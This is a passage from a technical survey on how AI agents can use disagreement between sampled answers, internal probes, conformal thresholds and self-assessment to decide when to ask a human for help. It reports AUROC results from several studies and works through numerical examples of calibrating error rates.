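| Whether samples support or contradict the main answer | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Semantic entropy ranked last for every model except one, for which only stated confidence was worse. On these datasets, the average token probability of a single answer beat every sampling method and took a fraction of the computation. Sampling looked better across the whole range of tasks. With Llama 3.2 3B, three simpler comparisons between samples averaged 0.68 to 0.69, while stated confidence averaged 0.58.

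The form of the answers may explain part of the gap between these results and the earlier ones. Ciosek and colleagues also used Llama 3.2 3B, with five samples at a temperature of 1, but followed Farquhar and colleagues' procedure. Their count-based semantic entropy reached 0.71 to 0.86 on four datasets, with the 0.86 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. Li and colleagues found an average of only 0.52 on SVAMP and a similar dataset, where the models wrote out their reasoning.

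Two correct solutions that explain their steps differently may not entail each other, so an entailment test can put them in separate groups. Grouping solutions by their final number would avoid this. Word overlap, a much cruder measure, reached 0.69 on the same problems.

In Cherif's tests of four very small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, semantic entropy tended to be slightly higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, the opposite of the expected pattern. The models often converged on a common misconception when they were wrong and gave more varied answers when they were right.

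Self-consistency did better, with an AUROC of 0.64, but prompting the model to rate its own claims reached 0.69. This evidence is weak because it comes from 600 answers in a single run, and a third of the questions came from a dataset designed to elicit misconceptions. It is still a reason to check on labelled cases whether a given model makes more errors when its samples disagree more.

These results support comparing samples more than they support any particular formula for doing so. For question answering, token probabilities are worth trying first if the developer has access to them. Otherwise, the developer has little reason to assume that semantic entropy will beat a simpler comparison.

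### Predicting the entropy from inside the model

Sampling five to ten extra answers per request takes roughly five to ten times as much computation. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid the extra sampling by estimating the entropy from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally at each token.

The probe is a logistic regression that predicts from the hidden state of one answer whether the semantic entropy is high or low. To train it, the researchers run the model on a set of questions and save the hidden state from one answer to each. They also sample ten more answers to each question, compute the semantic entropy, and label it high or low. Training doesn't require knowing the right answers. In use, the probe needs only the one answer that the model would have produced anyway.

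The probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95 in the later layers, depending on the model and the dataset. They worked nearly as well on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. An agent could therefore decide to ask a human before generating an answer.

Kossen and colleagues also checked that the probe responded to the model's uncertainty and not just to the type of question. When they gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 26% to 78% and the true semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had been trained only on questions without passages.

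An alternative is to train a probe directly on whether the answers are right. On the kinds of question used in training, these probes and the entropy probes found errors about equally well. On new datasets, the entropy probes were better by 2 to 11 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) but did not match the sampling methods.

Li and colleagues found the opposite on some tasks. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 0.81 on question answering, against 0.63 for semantic entropy, and 0.83 against 0.51 on arithmetic. With Llama 3.2 3B, both methods scored 0.66 on question answering. Training the probe on many questions could average out some of the noise in entropies estimated from five samples. But that seems unlikely to explain the arithmetic result, because semantic entropy barely distinguished right from wrong answers there. Perhaps the explanation is in how the probe was fitted.

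A probe requires access to the model's internals, which rules out models that a developer can reach only through a provider's interface.

### Getting more from each sample

Ciosek and colleagues, at Spotify, also sample answers but estimate the entropy from fewer of them. The count-based formula treats the observed shares as the true probabilities, so it gives an entropy of zero whether two samples agree or ten do. A better estimate should allow for the fact that two samples could easily agree by chance.

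Their method starts with a belief about how the model's probability might be spread over the possible meanings, updates this belief with each sample, and averages the entropy over all the distributions that are still plausible. The belief is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities. Each meaning *j* has a weight *a*ⱼ, equal to a small starting value plus the number of samples with that meaning. If the weights add up to *A*, the average entropy is

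ψ(*A* + 1) − Σ (*a*ⱼ/*A*) ψ(*a*ⱼ + 1),

where ψ is the digamma function, a smooth function that grows roughly like a logarithm.

Suppose there are two possible meanings, each with a starting weight of 1. If two samples agree, the weights are 3 and 1 and the estimate is 0.46. If ten samples agree, the weights are 11 and 1 and the estimate is 0.25. Unlike the count-based version, the estimate falls as the evidence for agreement grows.

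Token probabilities narrow the belief further. If the model generates an answer with probability 0.95, the meaning of that answer has a probability of at least 0.95. If only two meanings are possible, that single sample establishes that the entropy is at most 0.20. The number of possible meanings is usually unknown, so the method also learns from 200 training prompts how many to expect.

The program also uses the belief to decide when to stop. It keeps sampling until the variance of its entropy estimate is small enough, so it takes more samples for doubtful requests than for clear ones. In tests with three models and four datasets, this method matched the AUROC of the earlier estimators with 41% fewer samples on average.

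The Bayesian estimate improves on counting most when there are few samples. For Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, it scored 0.77 with two samples, compared with 0.70 for counting. With five samples, the scores were 0.79 and 0.78. However, the full method needs token probabilities, and a developer who has those could instead use the token probability of one answer. Ciosek and colleagues included a version of that as a baseline. The Bayesian estimate beat it with both Llama models, even with one sample, but needed at least three samples to beat it with the larger Mistral model.

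### From disagreement to a question

All these tests measure whether disagreement predicts a wrong answer, but deciding when to ask also requires knowing whether the user can resolve the disagreement. DeepSeek-V3's samples disagreed about Adam Kalai's birthday because the model lacked that information, while the samples in the meeting example disagree because the request is ambiguous.

Entropy alone does not show whether samples differ in how they read the request or in what they claim about the world. Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the distribution of the data. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) criticises the original work on semantic entropy for lacking a proper theoretical grounding and derives semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric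 uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues don't separate the two kinds, and they attribute the errors their method detects to a lack of knowledge. Whichever label is right, a developer who sees an entropy of 0.90 still has to find out how the samples differ.

One way to do this is to measure disagreement over what the user might want instead of over the answers. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) introduces INTENT-SIM, which estimates the entropy over the user's possible intentions and uses it to decide when a clarifying question is worthwhile. The birthday question should have low entropy by this measure, and the meeting request should have high entropy.

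The method was tested on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. When the system could ask about only 10% of the examples, its performance improved twice as much as when it chose the examples at random. Clarifying a random tenth of the examples should yield about a tenth of the gain available from clarifying all of them, so the method captured roughly a fifth. Most of the possible gain was therefore in examples the system did not ask about.

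*Let Me Clarify* (2026) cites evidence that language models often struggle to represent ambiguity explicitly, although researchers have used the spread of the models' samples as a proxy for ambiguity. It also cites a survey which found that research has shifted toward systems that detect ambiguity and resolve it by interacting with the user.

A short programming request can also have several readings, and *ClarifyGPT* (2023) adds a step to code generation to clarify the user's intention. Running two sampled programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs tests equivalence more directly than entailment does.

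Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicate names from a list, and the model writes ten versions. Versions that behave alike go in the same group, even if their code looks completely different. Given the list "Anna, anna, Ben", six versions keep all three names, three treat "Anna" and "anna" as the same name, and one crashes. The entropy is again 0.90. Since the versions disagree on this input, the model could ask the user whether capital letters matter.

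This test can detect only the differences that its inputs expose. If every test list used consistent capitals, the nine working versions would give identical outputs and the agent would not ask. Comparing the text of the programs requires no test inputs, but it treats differences in style as differences in behaviour. In Li and colleagues' tests on two coding datasets, measures of textual similarity between samples had average AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the model and the measure.

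Whatever the agent compares, the developer still has to choose a cutoff. An entropy of 0.90 can go with very different error rates for different models and tasks. Cherif puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing the entropy by its maximum, ln *K*, so 0.90 becomes 0.39 for ten samples. The developer still needs labelled cases to measure how often the agent goes wrong when it acts on a score of 0.39.

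## Setting a guaranteed threshold on sampled answers

Conformal methods can use disagreement between sampled answers to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, because the guarantee also holds for scores computed only from text. This is most useful for models whose providers hide the token probabilities that KnowNo uses.

### Answer frequency as the score

Sampling can estimate a hidden probability. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, calculate that it takes 9,604 samples to estimate an answer's probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Conformal prediction doesn't need that precision, since it uses only the order of the scores. Su, Luo and colleagues suggest drawing about 30 samples and basing the nonconformity score on how often each answer appears. In the simplest version, the score is one minus the answer's frequency. If the correct answer to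 a calibration question never appears among the samples, its score is infinite.

Suppose the office assistant draws ten samples for each of 19 past requests. The correct answer appears in all ten samples for 6 requests, nine samples for 4 requests, seven for 3, five for 2, three for 3, and none for 1. At a 10% target failure rate, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, 0.7, so the assistant keeps any answer that appears in at least three of the ten samples. For the meeting on "next Friday", it keeps 16 October (six samples) and 9 October (three), drops 17 October (one), and asks the user to choose.

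Ties make this threshold coarse. With ten samples, a score can take only ten finite values, and in the example the 16th, 17th and 18th scores are all 0.7. A user who accepts a 20% failure rate therefore gets the same threshold, and is asked the same questions, as one who accepts 10%.

Su and colleagues break ties with two further terms. Their full score is

−*F* + *λ*₁*H* − *λ*₂*S*,

where *F* is the answer's frequency, *H* is the entropy of the samples divided by its maximum, and *S* is the answer's similarity in meaning to the most common answer. The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much the extra terms count.

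The entropy term can make an agent less likely to ask for help when its samples are more divided. It raises the score of every answer to a divided request, so fewer stay in the set. Suppose *λ*₁ = 0.5, the threshold is −0.15, and the similarity term is left out. If ten samples split 7–3, the second answer scores −0.17 and stays, so the set has two answers and the agent asks. If they split 6–3–1, the second answer scores −0.11 and drops out, leaving one answer, so the agent acts alone on the more divided request. Coverage holds in both cases, but a method designed to produce small sets doesn't necessarily make the agent ask at the right moments. Adding random noise would break the ties without this effect.

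Su and colleagues tested the full score on Llama 2 13B without using the model's token probabilities, and compared it with methods that used them. On TriviaQA at a 25% failure rate, the sets averaged 1.43 answers, against 1.59 for standard conformal prediction on token probabilities, and coverage was 75.3%. On WebQuestions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, the sets were larger at a 35% failure rate (5.33 answers against 4.61) but smaller at 40% and above. Doing without token probabilities therefore did little harm in these tests. The lowest failure rates in these comparisons were 20% for TriviaQA and 35% for WebQuestions, which many users would find too high for an agent acting on their behalf.

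### Sampling until the set is good enough

In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) vary the number of samples for each request, as Ciosek and colleagues do, but they calibrate the decision to stop. Their program draws an answer and adds it to a set unless the answer is too similar to one already there or the model gives it too low a likelihood. The program stops when a confidence score for the whole set reaches a threshold, or after 20 samples.

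Quach and colleagues choose the similarity limit, the likelihood limit and the stopping threshold so that, with 95% confidence over the draw of calibration data, the final set contains an acceptable answer in at least a share 1 − ε of new cases. They use the same binomial test as R2-VLA but don't divide the 5% among the candidate settings. Instead, they use one part of the calibration data to order the candidates from most to least likely to pass. They then test them in that order on the remaining data, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. A bad setting can get through only if the first bad one in the order passes, which has at most a 5% chance.

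The experiments covered chest X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA, each with a different model. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average failure rate never exceeded the target. The two most useful confidence scores were the sum of the likelihoods of the answers in the set and the highest single likelihood. On TriviaQA, averaged over the achievable targets, both produced sets less than half the size of those from a rule that only counted samples. Counting is the only one of these rules that works without token probabilities. In a later comparison by Su and colleagues, however, their frequency-based score produced slightly smaller sets than conformal language modelling with token probabilities, with 1.43 answers per set against 1.55 at the 25% rate.

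The guarantee depends on how the developer decides whether an answer is acceptable. For X-rays, Quach and colleagues accepted a report if an automatic labeller gave it the same labels for 14 conditions as the radiologist's report. In one case the program stopped sampling at a report that placed scarring in the wrong lung, because the labels don't distinguish left from right. An agent using this check could meet its target and still send a surgeon to the wrong side. *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (2025) adapts the method to output in a formal language.

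### What more careful calibration cannot fix

Neither method can include an answer in the set if the model never produced it. If the right answer has a 5% chance of appearing in each sample, 20 independent samples will all miss it with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The threshold only determines which sampled answers to keep, so changing it can't recover the missing answer. Drawing more samples makes a miss less likely, but only if the model has some chance of giving the right answer.

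This limits how low a failure rate the user can choose. Suppose 15% of requests are this hard and the model always finds the right answer to the others. With 20 samples, the set lacks the right answer in 0.15 × 36%, or 5.4%, of all requests, so a 5% target cannot be met. Quach and colleagues explain that, in general, the lowest achievable rate is the share of cases in which the maximum number of samples contains no acceptable answer. If the target is lower than that, their procedure finds no valid setting and returns nothing. With the frequency score, the calibration threshold becomes infinite, which formally means keeping every possible text, not just the sampled ones.

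An agent can still ask in such cases, but it should add KnowNo's "an option not listed here" to the sampled answers.

### Abstaining when too few samples agree

An agent that can decline to answer doesn't need the right answer among its samples. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) calibrates how much a model's sampled answers must agree before it responds. The model generates one answer at temperature zero and ten more at 0.9, then judges how many of the ten match the first. If the count is below the threshold, the model abstains, and an agent could ask a person instead.

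The developer runs this on *N* labelled questions and picks the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers given + 1) / (*N* + 1) ≤ ε.

The "+ 1" in the numerator allows for the next answer being wrong. The formula applies conformal risk control, which extends the conformal guarantee from coverage to other losses, provided the loss never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. Here the loss is 1 when the model answers wrongly and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains. At a 5% target, the formula requires at least 19 calibration cases. With 10 or 15, the model in the experiments abstained every time.

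The guarantee limits the share of all questions, including those on which the model abstains, that get a wrong answer. At a 10% target, at most 10 questions in 100 get a wrong answer, on average over possible calibration sets.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested Gemini Pro on 1,000 TriviaQA questions and 4,000 from Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when somebody could have gone somewhere. The table shows the results with the largest calibration sets. The expected match count replaces the whole-number count with an average of the possible counts, weighted by their token probabilities. The last column divides wrong answers by the share of questions answered.

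| Dataset and target | Signal | Wrong, of all questions | Abstained | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Match count | 6.5% | 11.2% | 7% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Token probability | 8.4% | 21.9% | 11% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 1.5% | 40.5% | 3% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Token probability | 3.8% | 61.4% | 10% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Expected match count | 14.2% | 11.5% | 16% |
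| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0% | 100% | – |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Token probability | 6.2% | 54.4% | 14% |

Every method stayed under its target. On Temporal Sequences, where answers are often long, the match count abstained far less often than token probability. On TriviaQA with a 10% target, the match count abstained on every question. Even its strictest threshold, agreement from all ten samples, must have let through wrong answers on about a tenth of all questions, and a whole-number count allows nothing stricter short of abstaining on every question. The expected match count avoided this problem because it can take fractional values, but it needs token probabilities.

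As with the X-ray reports, a person or a model has to judge which answers are right. For Temporal Sequences, Gemini Pro judged its own answers by rating how similar they were to the reference. A manual check of 100 ratings found 4 mistakes, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculate that the true error rate could exceed the measured one by up to 5 percentage points, which is as large as the 5% target itself. They calibrated the judge's threshold separately from the abstention threshold. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes how to set both together from one calibration set.

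### Errors among the requests the agent handles alone

The TriviaQA results show how the overall failure rate can differ from the error rate when an agent acts alone. With the expected match count, tightening the target from 20% to 10% halved the wrong answers as a share of all questions. But the share of given answers that were wrong rose from 16% to 20%, about the same as in a run that abstained on only 3% of the questions. The model met the stricter target only by answering less often, and abstaining at random would have had much the same effect.

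The error rate among the answers given is harder to limit because it can rise when the threshold becomes stricter, so this form of conformal risk control doesn't apply. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which searches for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range, can fail for the same reason.

A developer can instead test each threshold on the requests it would leave to the agent. Suppose there are 400 labelled requests, ten samples for each, and four candidate thresholds:

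| Samples that must agree | Handled alone | Wrong | Wrong, of all 400 | Wrong, of those handled alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 360 | 60 | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| At least 7 | 300 | 33 | 8.3% | 11.0% |
| At least 9 | 220 | 13 | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| All 10 | 160 | 6 | 1.5% | 3.8% |

If the user wants wrong actions on at most 10% of all requests, the developer can require 7 samples to agree, because (33 + 1)/401 is 8.5%. The agent then asks a human on 25% of requests. But 11% of the actions it takes without asking are wrong, so this threshold doesn't meet a 10% limit on those actions alone.

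The binomial test can show whether a stricter threshold meets the limit. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of 6 or fewer errors in 160 ("all 10") would be 0.3%, and the chance of 13 or fewer in 220 ("at least 9") would be 2.2%. The developer can test the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, as Quach and colleagues do with their candidates. At the 5% level, "all 10" and "at least 9" pass and "at least 7" fails, so the agent acts alone when at least 9 samples agree, and the help rate is 45%. Dividing the 5% among the four thresholds would leave only "all 10", with a help rate of 60%.

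In this example, the stronger guarantee raises the share of requests on which the agent asks a human by 20 percentage points. It also requires independent cases, including enough that the agent handles alone. Even with no errors, the agent must handle at least 29 calibration requests alone before any threshold can pass, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proves a similar limit for accepted answers without such a test. The method multiplies the scores for successive parts of an answer and accepts the answer if the product is at least 1 − ε. For example, scores of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.97 multiply to 0.91, which is high enough when ε is 10%. The proof assumes that each score is the true probability that the part is correct, given what came before. Conformal prediction does not need this assumption.

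### Several models deciding together

Disagreement can also come from different models. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate multiple-choice questions for up to four rounds. After each round, the system averages the models' probabilities for each option and records the leading option's probability and its margin over the next. It then finds the calibration debates with the most similar values at that round and calculates how often their leading option was right.

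The system then subtracts one allowance for differences between those debates and the current one, and another for sampling error. It acts if the result is high enough. Otherwise the debate continues, and after the fourth round the system passes the question to a person. This method estimates reliability for debates like the current one, whereas the guarantee from conformal abstention holds only on average over all questions.

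The user sets a limit on wrong actions as a share of all questions. Wang and colleagues subtract 3 percentage points from this limit to allow for an unlucky calibration set, and 2 more for information that the two recorded numbers leave out. The remainder is the error rate the system may accept when it acts. They also derive an upper bound on the error rate among the questions the system handles alone, and this bound rises as the system handles fewer questions alone.

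| Benchmark | Wrong after four rounds | Budget | Handled alone | Wrong when acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 28% | 11% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71% | 6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 76% | 3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84% | 4% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9% | 30% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53% | 18% |

The system was clearly more accurate on the questions it answered itself, but the error budgets were too high to test the guarantee much. Each budget is higher than the error rate after four rounds, so a system that never asked a person would have stayed within all six. Wang and colleagues say the budgets for MuSR and GPQA reflect too little calibration data and are not meant for real use.

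The allowance for sampling error makes small budgets difficult. It is 7.6 percentage points even with 512 similar debates, the most the system uses. With another 5 points held in reserve, the system can never act on a budget below about 12.6%, even if the leading option was right in all 512 debates.

The guarantee also isn't distribution-free, because it assumes that debates with similar numbers are equally reliable to within the first allowance, and that the two numbers leave out little that matters. Wang and colleagues provide checks that can expose serious violations but can't prove that the assumptions hold.

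On the four larger benchmarks, a simpler rule chose which questions to act on about as well as the full system. When Wang and colleagues tuned a threshold on the leading option's probability to act equally often, its accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the full system's. They argue that their method's advantage is that it turns a stated budget into a rule before deployment, without searching for a threshold on each task. A developer who already has labelled cases can run that search with little effort, then test the chosen threshold on fresh cases with the binomial test above, which makes no assumption about similar debates.

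## Choosing a signal for an agent that uses tools

The threshold rules for sampled answers assume that you can tell whether two answers match. That is harder for an agent that changes flight bookings, because each run produces a conversation with a customer, a series of database searches and some altered records. To use disagreement between runs as a signal, a developer first has to decide which of these to compare.

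### When two runs count as the same

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move her flight to the next day, and the developer runs the agent three times:

- Run 1 messages the customer, looks up the booking, searches for flights, and changes the booking to the 9:00 flight.
- Run 2 messages the customer, searches for flights, looks up the booking, searches again, and changes the booking to the 14:00 flight.
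- Run 3 messages the customer, looks up the booking, searches for flights, cancels the booking, and makes a new one on the 9:00 flight at the same price.

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compare several measures of agreement between such runs. The simplest checks whether both runs start with the same type of action. Another divides the number of distinct action types found in both runs by the number found in either. Runs 1 and 2 use the same four types, so they score 1. Runs 1 and 3 share three of the six types they use between them, so they score 0.5.

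To compare the order of actions in two runs, a program counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, divides that number by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Inserting one search turns run 1 into run 2, so their agreement is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Turning run 1 into run 3 takes one substitution and one insertion, so their agreement is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

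| Compared with run 1 | First action | Set of actions | Order of actions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Different |
| Run 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Same |

The action measures rank these runs in the wrong order. They use only the type of each action and ignore details such as which flight the agent chose, so run 2 looks closer to run 1 even though the customer ends up on a different flight.

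Bouchard and Chauhan give both transcripts to a second language model, a small version of Gemini, which judges whether the runs leave the request in the same final state. This judge does not receive the task's hidden instructions or the benchmark's verdict, so it can only compare the runs with each other. They tested it on pairs of runs where they could use the database to determine whether the two were equivalent. Of the pairs the judge labelled equivalent, 88% were, and it correctly labelled 93% of all the equivalent pairs.

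A program can also compare the closing messages from different runs, as it would compare answers to a question. But a closing message is only the agent's report of what it did, and two runs can both end with "your flight has been changed" after booking different flights.

### Five models on four sets of tasks

Bouchard and Chauhan tested how well each of these measures predicted whether an agent's first run at a task had succeeded. They used 478 tasks, most of them from τ²-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The rest came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use. Five models, mostly small ones, attempted every task first at temperature 0 and then three more times at 0.7.

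They also tested token probabilities and self-assessment. For self-assessment, the model receives the transcript up to its last action and judges whether it completed the task. It either states a probability in words, or it answers "True" or "False" and the program reads the token probability of "True".

For each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, Bouchard and Chauhan took the best AUROC in each family of signals, then averaged these:

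| Family | Versions to pick from | Mean of the best AUROCs | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on actions | 4 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Self-assessment | 2 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement on outcome | 1 | 0.686 | 0.868 |
| Token probabilities | 12 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Agreement on closing message | 1 | 0.603 | 0.832 |

Picking the best version after seeing the results inflates the averages, especially for families with more versions. A developer has to choose a version in advance and will usually do worse than these averages. The inflation is largest for token probabilities, which had 12 versions. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, the best of 12 uninformative, independent scores would average about 0.6 on samples this small. The 12 versions are correlated, so luck would raise their best score by less, but 0.628 is still weak evidence that token probabilities help. Outcome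 agreement had only one version, so its 0.686 is not inflated in this way, and it may well be as good as the two families above it.

The 0.686 is only slightly higher than the AUROC of a much simpler signal, the number of turns in a run. Failed runs tend to be longer, and Bouchard and Chauhan report that turn count predicts failure on the three τ²-bench datasets with an AUROC of about 0.66, averaged over models and datasets. Outcome agreement reached 0.68 on the same datasets but needed three extra runs per task.

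Oh and colleagues tested two larger models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, on the retail and telecom tasks. Token probabilities averaged over each run had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66, about the same range as the models' stated confidence, and neither signal was consistently better. They did not test agreement between runs.

### Signals that point the wrong way

An agent's run contains many actions, so a program that uses token probabilities has to combine them into one score. It can take the average over all turns, the lowest value, or the value at the first or last turn. This choice can matter more than anything else about the signal. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, the probability of the action had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over turns and 0.23 when taken from the first turn. For GPT-4o mini, the lowest per-token score had an AUROC of 0.72 on the retail tasks but 0.24 on the telecom tasks.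 A trigger using that score on the telecom tasks would tend to ask for help in a larger share of the successful runs than of the failing ones.

Of the 240 AUROCs for token probabilities, 91 were below 0.5. Many of these are probably noise, since only 21 had a 95% confidence interval entirely below 0.5. But if none of the scores carried any information, chance would produce only about 6 such intervals, so some of the reversals are real. Fifteen of the 21 were on the telecom tasks. A developer could fix a reversed signal by flipping its sign, but would need labelled runs from the same model and kind of task to know it was reversed.

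Outcome agreement failed in a different way, with its AUROC falling to 0.34 for GPT-4o mini on the telecom tasks, where the model succeeded only 11% of the time. Agreement helps when successful runs resemble each other more than failed runs do. Over the three τ²-bench datasets, the judge found matching outcomes in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 22% of pairs where only one did, and 40% of pairs where both failed.

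These figures show how a low success rate can reverse the signal. If each rerun has an 11% chance of success, a successful run will match

0.11 × 95% + 0.89 × 22% = 30%

of the reruns on average, while a failed run will match

0.11 × 22% + 0.89 × 40% = 38%.

The failed run therefore looks more reliable. With these averages, the reversal happens whenever the success rate is below about 20%. The 0.34 comes from only 12 successful runs, and Qwen2.5-7B, which also succeeded in 11% of telecom tasks, showed no reversal. Still, a developer should be wary of using agreement for an agent that usually fails.

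Self-assessment was most useful on the Berkeley tasks, where the probability of "True" had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 for every model. On the airline tasks, its AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both succeeded in 74% of airline tasks, but the AUROC was 0.36 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.66 for MiniMax-M3, so a model's success rate is a poor guide to whether it can judge its own work. Outcome agreement had an AUROC of 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on the same tasks. Because the confidence intervals were wide, this was the only model for which agreement was clearly better than self-assessment on the airline tasks.

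### Getting the signal before the action

All these scores come from finished runs, but a trigger has to work before the agent does something it can't undo. Learning that a run probably failed doesn't help much if the agent has already cancelled the customer's ticket.

Sampling only the next action can give an earlier signal. Bouchard and Chauhan tried this with GPT-4o mini on the 50 airline tasks. At each of the 647 decisions in the original runs, they had the model propose five alternative next actions without carrying them out. On average, the proposals named the action it had taken 92% of the time. They tried five ways of turning this agreement into a score for the whole run, and the best had an AUROC of 0.588.

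The test is too small to support firm conclusions, because only 12 of the 50 runs succeeded. Full reruns did only slightly better for this model on these tasks (AUROC 0.647, confidence interval 0.46 to 0.81). The test also compared only the names of actions, not their details, so five proposals to change the booking to five different flights would count as perfect agreement. Comparing the details might work better. Because the score covers the whole run, the test does not show whether disagreement at a given step means that the next action is wrong, which a trigger has to detect.

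Sampling only the next action also can't show what would have happened later. Two different actions may lead to the same outcome, or the samples may agree at every step and the run may still end badly. Full reruns show these outcomes, but they have to be done somewhere safe. Lin and colleagues point out that repeating a run that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment, so the repeat no longer measures the same event.

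A developer with a safe copy of the environment could have the agent attempt the task there several times before acting in the real one. When the results differ, the agent would ask a person. This seems practical for a coding agent that works on a copy of the files. It is harder for a customer-service agent, because real customers won't repeat the same conversation several times. Bouchard and Chauhan used a simulated customer, so some of the disagreement they measured may come from differences in what the customer wrote.

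Three rehearsals roughly quadruple the cost of a task, while the judge that compares them cost only $0.002 per task. Cutting the rehearsals from three to one lowered the average AUROC of outcome agreement on τ²-bench from 0.68 to 0.63. The AUROC was still rising at three rehearsals, so more might help further.

### Stated confidence against the step number

Lin and colleagues tested what stated confidence adds by comparing it at every step with a baseline that predicts success from the step number alone. The baseline is a logistic regression fitted to other runs to estimate how often the agent succeeds after reaching step 5, step 20 and so on.

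In ALFWorld, the step-number baseline performed much better than the model's stated chance of finishing the game, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 against 0.293 for Llama-3.1-8B. Step number works well there because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue towards the 50-step limit. Qwen averaged 16 steps and a 97% success rate on the easiest type of task, compared with 46 steps and 13.5% on the hardest.

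The agent's confidence in its individual actions was more useful than its forecast for the whole game. Lin and colleagues multiplied these confidences as the run went on, and for Qwen the product ranked runs about as well as the step number did (0.732). Because the product usually shrinks with every step, it may mostly reflect the step number.

The results were different on HotpotQA, where an agent answers questions by looking up articles. Most runs there took about three steps, so the step number carried little information. For Qwen2.5-32B, stated confidence scored 0.591 and the baseline scored 0.562, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated confidence was clearly better at ranking runs, although the percentages it stated were much too high.

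Labelled runs can correct confidence percentages that are too high, but they can't do much to fix a score that ranks runs poorly. The usual correction maps each stated value to the success rate observed for that value, and it never reverses the order of two values. For Llama on ALFWorld, it produced almost perfectly calibrated probabilities by giving nearly every run the same low number, which can't be used to decide which runs need help.

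The step number is limited as a trigger because, at any given step, it is the same for every run, so the only rule it supports is to ask after a certain number of steps. That rule is sensible for catching a stuck agent, but it can't prevent a mistake on step 2. The step number is more useful for testing other signals, because a score that looks informative may only be tracking the length of the run.

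In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), GPT-5.1 stated its confidence at each step in ALFWorld, and the geometric mean of these values predicted success with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the prompt. When Matsnev replaced every stated value with a random number, the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.94. Failed runs were longer, and a geometric mean of values between 0 and 1 tends to fall as a run gets longer, even when the values are random.

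### Uncertainty about the request

A single confidence score doesn't show what kind of help the agent needs. If a user asks a shopping agent for a shirt, the agent may be unsure because the shop has many similar shirts, or because the user never mentioned a size. It needs to ask the user only in the second case.

Matsnev's method has the model report two numbers at each step. Before choosing an action, it rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (only one correct reading) to 1 (critical details missing). It then chooses an action and states its confidence that this action will help. If the incompleteness rating is 0.5 or more, the agent asks the user for clarification instead of acting.

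To test this, Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. "Put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". The agent's questions were scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of its questions that concerned an incomplete request) and recall (the share of incomplete requests it asked about):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

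In WebShop, the average F1 across five models rose from 0.18 with a single confidence score to 0.46 with two numbers. In ALFWorld, it rose from 0.39 to 0.68. The single-score agents could also ask for clarification, but no number triggered their questions.

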